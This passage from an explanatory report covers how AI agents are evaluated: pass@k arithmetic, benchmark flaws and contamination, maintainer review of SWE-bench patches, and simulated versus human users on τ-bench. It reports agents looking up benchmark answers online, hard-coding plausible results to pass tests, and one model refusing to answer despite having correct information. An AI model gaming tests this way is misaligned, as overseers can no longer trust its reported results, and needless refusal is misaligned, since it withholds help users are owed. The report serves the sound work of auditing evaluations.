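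Reliability needs separate arithmetic. When testers have run a task n times with c successes, they can estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k) by considering every possible group of k attempts out of the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a.

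If the refund agent tries one request eight times and succeeds six times, its average success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every group of four contains at least one success and pass@4 is 100%. All four attempts succeeded in 15 of the 70 groups, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

A quicker method is to raise 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%. That would be correct if 75% were the agent's true success rate, but it is an estimate from eight attempts. With such estimates, this shortcut gives answers that are too high on average, and counting groups avoids the bias. The 100% means only that the agent failed too rarely in these eight attempts for a group of four failures to exist, so the agent might still fail four times in a row in other attempts.

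For a whole benchmark, testers average these figures over the tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%). Three of the five failed runs were on the unsolved task, so the other two must have been on one or two other tasks. The agent therefore solved 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% to 90%). The differences are small here because the agent was fairly consistent. A developer who reported only pass@k could make a less consistent agent look far more dependable than it is.

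### What standardization buys

Because the tasks and grading are fixed, anyone can run another agent on the same test and compare the scores. The largest systematic attempt to do this is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The team ran hundreds of machines in parallel, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars each, whereas a single experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000.

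Because benchmarks are easy to repeat, researchers can change one thing at a time. Kapoor and colleagues made models reason for longer while keeping the scaffold and benchmark the same. Accuracy stayed level or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. They also ran the same models in different scaffolds. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold designed for the task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 cases.

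The choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's designers, Fable 5 scores 80.4% and GPT-5.5 scores 78.2%. The leaderboard lists margins of about two points for each score, so neither lead is certain. Still, the Terminus 2 scores are more useful for choosing a model to run in an in-house scaffold, and the Codex CLI and Claude Code scores are more useful for choosing a finished product.

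Standard runs also show how much it costs to reach a score. In Vals AI's October results, Opus 5.5 cost $0.50 per task, while Fable 5.1 cost $3.07 and scored 2.6 points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable 5's score on its Coding Agent Index at less than half the cost per task.

Benchmark comparisons can be misleading if the agent changes between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model without notice while keeping its name, so repeating the same test can produce a different score.

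### Passing without solving

A benchmark can be inexpensive and repeatable but still give wrong results. Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on known flaws in benchmarks. Its two main conditions are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers how designers report results, including whether they disclose known flaws.

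They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed were all requests that a good agent should refuse. This is an example of broken task validity, and the designers could have discovered it quickly by running a do-nothing agent themselves.

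Zhu and colleagues measured several other flaws, including one in CVE-Bench that they then repaired:

| Benchmark | Work the agent does | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
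| CVE-Bench | Attacks on websites | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | About 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use of the Chrome browser | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The entry for SWE-Lancer describes what an agent could do, not observed behaviour. Finding out how agents got their scores requires reading the logs. Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for suspicious behaviour, and checked a sample of the findings by hand. In eight cases, agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, looked up the benchmark's answers in the published dataset or in a paper. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible-looking results straight into their code to pass the tests.

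Eight lookups would barely change an average, but the logs also revealed a more serious error, unrelated to the agents' behaviour. A scaffold in τ-bench's official repository included real test tasks among the worked examples it showed the model. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs with this scaffold and had to discard them.

### When maintainers review the code

A software project may not want a solution even if it passes every test without cheating. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited them from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 tasks. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people and which from AI.

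Because reviewers' standards vary, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides an agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so if maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Across all tasks, agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

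METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, and that better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The human baseline of 68% is also uncertain. It is based on 47 patches, which gives a 95% range of about 55% to 81%, and METR's published margins do not include this uncertainty. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller than reported, but even a baseline of 55% would leave a considerable gap.

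The study also found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which suggests that the choice of grader can affect rankings as well as scores. On a newer benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, the ranking changes with the scoring method. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score for each model and a "tasteful" score that also takes account of a judge's view of the code and of design preferences. GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% on the basic score but trails it by 15.9% to 29.1% on the tasteful score.

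A similar pattern appeared with the models of November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, but that Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on two where a judge rates the finished work. A claim that one agent is "better at coding" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what judged the work.

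### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool Pylint require a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests checked for features the task didn't describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

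The 59.4% figure applies only to a group of tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model at the time had 80.9%, so there was hardly any room left to measure progress.

METR's results suggest that wrongly rejected patches are less common. When its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The check was small and covered three projects, so it may have missed the worst tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that faulty tests cause most failures on SWE-bench.

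OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorized material. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug report and the exact fix for the Django username task, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. An agent that has memorized this much can skip most of the work that the task is supposed to test.

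Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included memorized information about roughly which version of Django had introduced it. When a task is unfair, a model may be able to pass only by using memorized information, so the models with the most exposure to the task gain the most.

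OpenAI has a stake in this because it competes on the leaderboards it criticises. But outsiders can inspect the tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human programmers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

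The best models were scoring 80.3%, which would be out of reach if the broken 30% of tasks were all impossible. Some of those tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the models may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them; OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than before. Subtracting the broken tasks from the total would not give a corrected score, which would require repairing the tasks and running the agents again.

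### Why a benchmark can understate ability

An agent that could do a task may fail for incidental reasons. In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on the agent's requests, and a button that doesn't respond properly. A person watching a single long test could deal with the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, but nobody can do that for hundreds of automatic runs.

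On three of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused all of these failures, because an agent can meet a crashed browser and then fail for some other reason.

A benchmark's instructions can also lower an agent's score. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that, even after finding the correct information, it declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient, and it received the same score as if it had found nothing.

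Small budgets can also make benchmark scores understate what agents can do. When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, researchers can't spend thousands of dollars on each, even though an agent might need that much to succeed. The leaderboard team left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that running it would cost $20,000. A low-budget score is fair for a shop that would never spend more than a dollar on processing a refund, but it could be dangerously low for a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with an agent.

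### Repaired tasks, hidden tests and log reading

Defenders of benchmarks accept most of these criticisms and reply that the faults can be fixed. METR itself does not want people to stop using benchmarks to compare models. It objects to reading a score of 60% as proof that an agent can resolve 60% of real software issues.

One remedy is to repair the tasks. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to correct the inflated scores on CVE-Bench, and Terminal-Bench now issues numbered versions, with a procedure for carrying old results over to new versions. Repairs help, but they can miss flaws. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired benchmark, for which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and OpenAI kept 500, yet the later audit still found flaws. Some of these became visible only once agents had improved enough that most of their failures were on flawed tasks.

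Another remedy is secrecy. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent during a run, which prevents the agent from writing code to fit them but doesn't prevent training on published solutions. To prevent that, designers have to keep the tasks themselves private. OpenAI points to GDPval, whose tasks were written privately by professionals. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, and outsiders found the flaw in τ-bench. Keeping tasks private also offers less protection than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies now train models on tasks that closely resemble benchmarks, so an agent can be well prepared for a test it has never seen.

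Reading logs can reveal problems that neither of the other remedies can, such as an agent searching the web for the answers. It also distinguishes between failures that receive the same score. An agent that gives up on booking a flight and one that pays with the wrong credit card both score zero, but only the second has cost the customer money. However, the leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a language model has to do most of the reading, and it will mainly find the kinds of behaviour it is asked to look for.

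All three remedies require continuing work, and repairing a benchmark changes the test slightly. Scores from before and after a repair may differ because of the agent, the tasks or both.

### Tasks copied from real work

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the benchmark as a test of "real-world software issues". This is accurate about where the tasks came from. Users reported these bugs, programmers fixed them, and the agent works on the same large, untidy code. This is a considerable advantage over invented exercises, which tend to include only the difficulties their designers thought of.

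Designing an evaluation involves more than choosing where the tasks come from. SWE-bench runs agents in a sandbox, gives them no user to ask, and grades their work with a program. METR's study changed only the grader, replacing the program with the maintainers a contributor would face in practice, and scores dropped by 24 points.

The tasks also don't represent programming as a whole. All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and each is a bug or request that someone resolved and that came with tests. In METR's sample, the original fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. A high score is good evidence that an agent can make small, well-defined repairs to established projects, but weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work out what a client wants.

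*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "real-world" even more loosely. It calls τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, "a real-world agent benchmark", although a language model plays the customers. "Real-world" here seems to mean that situations of this kind occur in the world, which is also true of the lamp shop's made-up purchases.

Copying tasks from real work can make a benchmark less valid. The bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench were public for years before anyone used them as a test, which is how they ended up in training data. Programmers wrote the tests to check particular fixes and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. The people involved could clear up a vague report by asking each other questions, but the agent has only the report. OpenAI drew this lesson from its second audit, and now hopes for benchmarks that experienced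 developers write specifically to test models. These would have a weaker claim to be "real-world", but a capable agent could fairly pass their tasks.

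## Benchmarks with simulated users

A refund agent has to ask customers questions, such as which lamp they want to return, as a large part of its job, whereas a coding agent on SWE-bench can't ask anyone what a vague bug report means. A fixed list of requests can't test how well an agent asks questions, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply. Designers could hire people to play the customers, but *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues) describes human studies as costly, slow and hard to reproduce. Many interactive benchmarks therefore use a second language model as the customer.

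### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task begins with an instruction that only the simulated customer receives. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent gets the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the order database, but it has to learn everything else by talking to the customer.

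The two models then take turns. Between messages, the agent may call tools, for instance to look up the order or list the keyboards in stock. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the designers consider correct. If the task requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as the total refund, the program also searches the agent's messages for that text. Nothing else about the conversation affects the score, so an agent that needed 20 messages to exchange the thermostat scores the same as one that needed four.

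Since the grade depends mostly on the database, a simulator's mistakes can change the score without anyone noticing. If the simulated customer forgets the condition about the keyboard, the agent may exchange the wrong items and fail because of the simulator's mistake. A simulator's mistake can also let an agent pass when it shouldn't. *ARGUS* (2026) documents conversations that ended in the correct state although the simulated customer had taken a shortcut that broke its instructions. The false positive rate was 64.7% with the worst combination of simulator and model.

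### A benchmark with one customer

τ-bench meets most of the usual definition of a benchmark, since its tasks and scoring rule are fixed and its unit of analysis is the task. The customer's side of the conversation does vary, both from run to run and with what the agent writes. But if testers use the same simulator with the same prompt for every agent, they can fairly say which agent copes better with that simulator.

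Reading a score of 75% as the share of customers the agent would serve correctly treats the benchmark as a substitute for a user study. A user study samples people, who differ in patience, spelling and experience. Running 165 tasks with one simulator is more like having one actor play 165 parts, so adding tasks doesn't enlarge the sample of users. Two studies from 2026 investigated whether the simulator resembles real people by putting people in its place on τ-bench.

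### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations, and participants filled in a survey after each conversation. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, with the same agent (GPT-5.2) and grading program.

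The researchers summarize the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four scores compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeded, and one compares the survey answers. Each behaviour score is itself an average over several measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, their similarity is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

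This gives 100 when the two are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, so the similarity on that measurement is about 48. These are some of the larger differences in each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Measurement | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
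| Information | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave only a name and postcode, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote complete sentences, explained what it didn't know, and thanked the agent. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

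The simulators didn't all err in the same direction. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages. The measure of reactions to errors is rather crude, because it counts expressions such as "instead" even when the agent hasn't just made a mistake.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 100. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its score. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

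An average of six scores can also hide differences that matter to a developer. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors but only 45.1 for style. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9 overall, but the agent's success rates with Gemini as the simulated user were at least as close to the human results as its rates with DeepSeek. That closeness counts for one-sixth of the index, so a developer who only wants a realistic success rate might reasonably prefer Gemini despite its overall score.

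The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer all the facts and stay calm when something goes wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary these habits separately, so it doesn't show which of them helps the agent. The agent did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate people than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, so a simulator that lowers the score is not necessarily more realistic.

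Simulators were also poor substitutes for people in answering the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than participants did, by over half the length of the scale.

### Success by difficulty and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the simulator. With GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of almost nine points without changing the agent. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) was less sensitive to the choice of simulator. When several models were tried as the user, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on another.

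The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, they ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that succeeded every time. This gave six levels of difficulty, with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They measured the mismatch between simulator and people with a calibration error:

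calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded in 39.0% of those conversations, a gap of 21 points in the other direction. The weighted average gap over all six levels was 15.1 points.

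Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, a simulator can have the right average and still be badly calibrated. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as its 50.0% with the simulator on these tasks, but the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points.

The success rate for all US participants was 45.2%, less than five points below the simulated average of 50% on the same 18 tasks. The researchers balanced these tasks by difficulty so that the simulated average would be 50%. The full benchmark has a larger share of easy tasks, so the gap of 22 to 31 points between its simulated success rates (67.0% to 75.9%) and the participants' 45.2% is not a valid measure of how much simulators inflate success.

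Results also differed by dialect. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English used by many Black Americans, the agent succeeded in 39.4% of conversations and the calibration error was 20.3 points. The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. All the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and everyone in the comparison group was White, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

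No single simulator can match two groups whose success rates differ by 11 points, so one option is to simulate several kinds of user. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on the same 74 web browser tasks, first with the original wording and then as 44 simulated personas would ask for them. Average completion fell from 68.9% to 44.1%, and the agents' ranking changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was near the top on the original requests but seventh on those from simulated older people.

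Some of the fall in scores comes from the grading. In 11.2% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had stopped because the simulated user asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the checker counted this as a failure. Li and colleagues also warn that their personas may encode stereotypes. Their results show that agents are sensitive to how someone phrases a request, but can't show how well agents serve actual older people.

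### Why the two τ-bench studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the agent's job too easy. But Seshadri and colleagues find that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. Part of this disagreement probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty.

If the agent failed a task in every simulated run, its success rate with real people can't be lower, so any difference on those tasks will make the simulator look too harsh. Chance adds to this difference. An agent that really succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would succeed if the researchers ran the same simulator again. They used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to represent the simulator, so some of the 30.8-point gap is regression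 to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time.

The levels are unstable. In one of their own experiments, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when they told the simulator to be less polite, although the overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulators. They also found a calibration error of about eight points between groups of people. Because some error occurs even without a simulator, the 15.1 points should not be attributed entirely to the simulator.

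Regression to the mean doesn't explain the gap at the 60% level. It would tend to raise the success rate on those tasks towards the benchmark's average of about 68%, but with people the rate fell to 39%. This supports the view that simulated users make moderately difficult tasks too easy, although the evidence comes from only three tasks.

The studies also used different agents, and only one covered airline tasks. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to identify participants who had played their roles badly, and removed those conversations. This probably raised the success rate with people, in which case the true gap between people and simulators is larger than they report.

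In one study, the agent had a higher average success rate with the GPT-4o simulator than with US participants. In the other, it had a higher average success rate with most general-purpose simulators than with people. The evidence that simulators are too easy on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too hard on the most difficult tasks. New simulated runs on the same 18 tasks, with the same difficulty levels, would help settle the second point.

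### Paid role-players and real customers

The people in both studies were also acting. The researchers paid them to follow a script about someone else's order, and the orders involved no real goods or money. These participants replaced the simulator, but the tasks, sandbox and grader stayed the same. The result is a large user study rather than a field trial, because the participants had nothing at stake in the outcome.

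Acting from a script also affects what counts as success. If a participant gets tired and accepts the wrong keyboard, the program records a failure, but it would not be a failure if a real customer changed her mind and bought a different keyboard. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and judged that the user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 61% with people, which rises to 75% after excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment.

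Participants also considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, though known faults in τ-bench's grading may explain some of these disagreements. The 63.6% success rate with people could therefore underestimate the agent's success with real customers, who have no script to forget. It could also be an overestimate, since real customers may be angrier or less willing to keep answering questions.

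### Cost, repetition and checks

Simulators are popular mainly because they save money and time. Yao and colleagues put the cost of a task at $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so one pass through all 165 tasks would cost about $100. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, the 495 conversations in the larger study would take participants nearly 80 hours, and a developer would need to recruit new participants for every new version of the agent.

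Simulators can also repeat a request without learning from the previous attempt, whereas a person would know the shop's rules by the second one. This makes it possible to measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Simulators are useful for early screening too, because an agent that fails with polite, well-informed customers will probably struggle with difficult ones. However, passing the easy test doesn't show that the agent is ready.

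Developers may care more about which agent is better than about the exact success rate. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators rank agents as real users do. They used 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and other projects of their own. Six simulators replayed the sessions with nine agents, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The simulator that ranked the agents best had a rank correlation of 0.67, meaning it put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the right order. The simulator with the best overall score ordered about 26 correctly. This is enough to identify clearly weak agents, but a developer choosing between two similar ones could easily pick the wrong one.

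The simplest check on a simulator is to read a sample of its conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found serious errors by the simulated user in only four of 194 conversations. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulator broke the rules of the conversation on four of 50 tasks before its prompt was rewritten, and on none afterwards. These checks show that a simulator follows its instructions, which is necessary but not enough to make it behave like a person. They also need to be repeated for harder tasks. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that when a task contained seven pieces of information, only 12.6% of the best simulator's conversations were valid.

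Researchers can also test quality measures by deliberately adding faults to a simulator and checking whether the measures detect them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Three existing sets of measures detected five or six of them. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, which was developed on customer service rather than on projects like these, detected none. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. Still, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will give useful feedback. In two replays of the same session, neither with a planted fault, the simulated user worked with a different agent each time and called both agents' work "perfect", although one had delivered a logo and banner and the other had only written prompts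 for making them.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

They recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. Seshadri and colleagues add that developers should try several simulators and, where possible, include people from different backgrounds. The lamp shop could run its 200 requests with simulated customers after every software change, and ask recruits to try a selection of them before each release.

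## Small user studies and small-scale tests

Developers have to recruit people, usually one or two dozen, to learn how they deal with things a simulated customer doesn't have, such as a screen they might misread or a password they need to protect. They report this work as a "user study" or a "human evaluation", but papers also use both labels for tests in which nobody used the agent.

### Four kinds of human evaluation

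The labels "small user study" and "small-scale test" cover at least four activities: people using the agent, people rating its output, experts checking a few cases, and researchers trying their own system. Only studies in which people use the agent can show where users get stuck.

In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that users care about how an agent works as well as whether it finishes the task. They devised scores for the steps along the way, in a protocol since renamed AURA. Sixteen graduate-level participants then read pairs of finished conversations from τ-bench, in which GPT-4o had played the customer, and picked the more satisfactory one in each pair. Each participant judged three pairs from two models that both completed 26% of their tasks but had different average scores. Participants preferred the model with the higher average. Another three pairs came from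 two models with equal averages that completed 15% and 36% of their tasks, and participants preferred the one that completed more. Both results were statistically significant.

The participants only read transcripts. Unlike customers, they had nothing to return, didn't wait for replies, and saw two finished conversations side by side. The study is decent evidence that people notice more than the outcome when they read a transcript, but weak evidence about what satisfies customers.

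The significance tests also treated up to 48 votes per comparison as independent, although they came from 16 people. If n votes come in groups of m from the same person, and ρ is the correlation between one person's votes, they are worth about this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each reader casts three votes and the correlation between a reader's votes is 0.3, 48 votes carry as much information as 30 independent ones. A more serious limitation is that each comparison involved only one pair of models. Any other difference between the two, such as tone, could explain the preference, and adding more readers wouldn't rule that out.

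Experts who check a few cases are also closer to graders than to users. Mushtaq, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agents Judge Systematic Reviews Like Humans?*, built a system of AI agents that scores literature reviews against PRISMA, a standard reporting checklist. They ran it on five published reviews, had three experts score the same reviews from 0 to 5 on each item, and reported 84% agreement. A reader might take this to mean that the system and the experts gave the same score on 84% of items. The formula was actually:

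agreement = 100% − (mean error / 5) × 100%

Agreement of 84% means the system was off by 0.8 points on average. This is a generous way to measure agreement. A program that gave every item 2.5 would always score at least 50%, and one that gave every item 4 would score 87% if the experts' scores were evenly divided among 3, 4 and 5. Without a baseline of this kind, the 84% is hard to interpret. It also doesn't match the published breakdown by section, where agreement ranges from 81% to 97% and a plain average would be at least 88%.

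Some authors test their own systems or recruit whoever is available. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of research on making websites usable for people with disabilities, found that many studies relied on authors, students or developers, often instead of the intended users. Others gave no information about participants. An author knows which requests the system handles well and how to phrase them, so a successful demonstration shows that the software runs but not how well a newcomer could use it. Testing without the intended users is especially risky in accessibility research, because a sighted developer may not notice what makes a page unusable with a screen reader.

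The label "user study" often doesn't reveal whether people used a system or only judged its outputs. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes survey papers, lists among its contributions that "A user study further validates the practical value of the generated surveys." That sentence would be equally true if people had only read the surveys. Participant counts don't help either if reviewers follow a rule like ReviewPilot's, which includes people who only rated outputs.

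### Watching 31 people use commercial agents

Researchers in human-computer interaction have a fairly standard way to study people using a system. They recruit participants, set them a few tasks, and ask them to think aloud while they work. If they are comparing several versions, they vary the order so that practice doesn't favour one. They finish with questionnaires and an interview. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) used this design to find out whether ordinary people could use agents for the tasks that companies advertise.

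The researchers first sorted the advertised uses of 102 products into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as documents, and providing research or advice. They chose one task to represent each group. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both of which could control a web browser.

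The researchers advertised on social media and chose 13 of the 841 people who filled in a screening questionnaire, to get a range of ages, occupations and experience with chatbots. They found another 18 through Prolific, a recruitment website. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each received $25 for an hour on Zoom, which included two 20-minute tasks. The researchers spread the combinations of task and agent about evenly across participants.

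During the tasks, the interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next, but generally didn't explain the interface, since help would have hidden the confusion that such a study is meant to reveal. Participants also filled in the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and answered open questions, such as what they would change if they had a magic wand. Two of the researchers then labelled the difficulties in the interviews and grouped them into themes.

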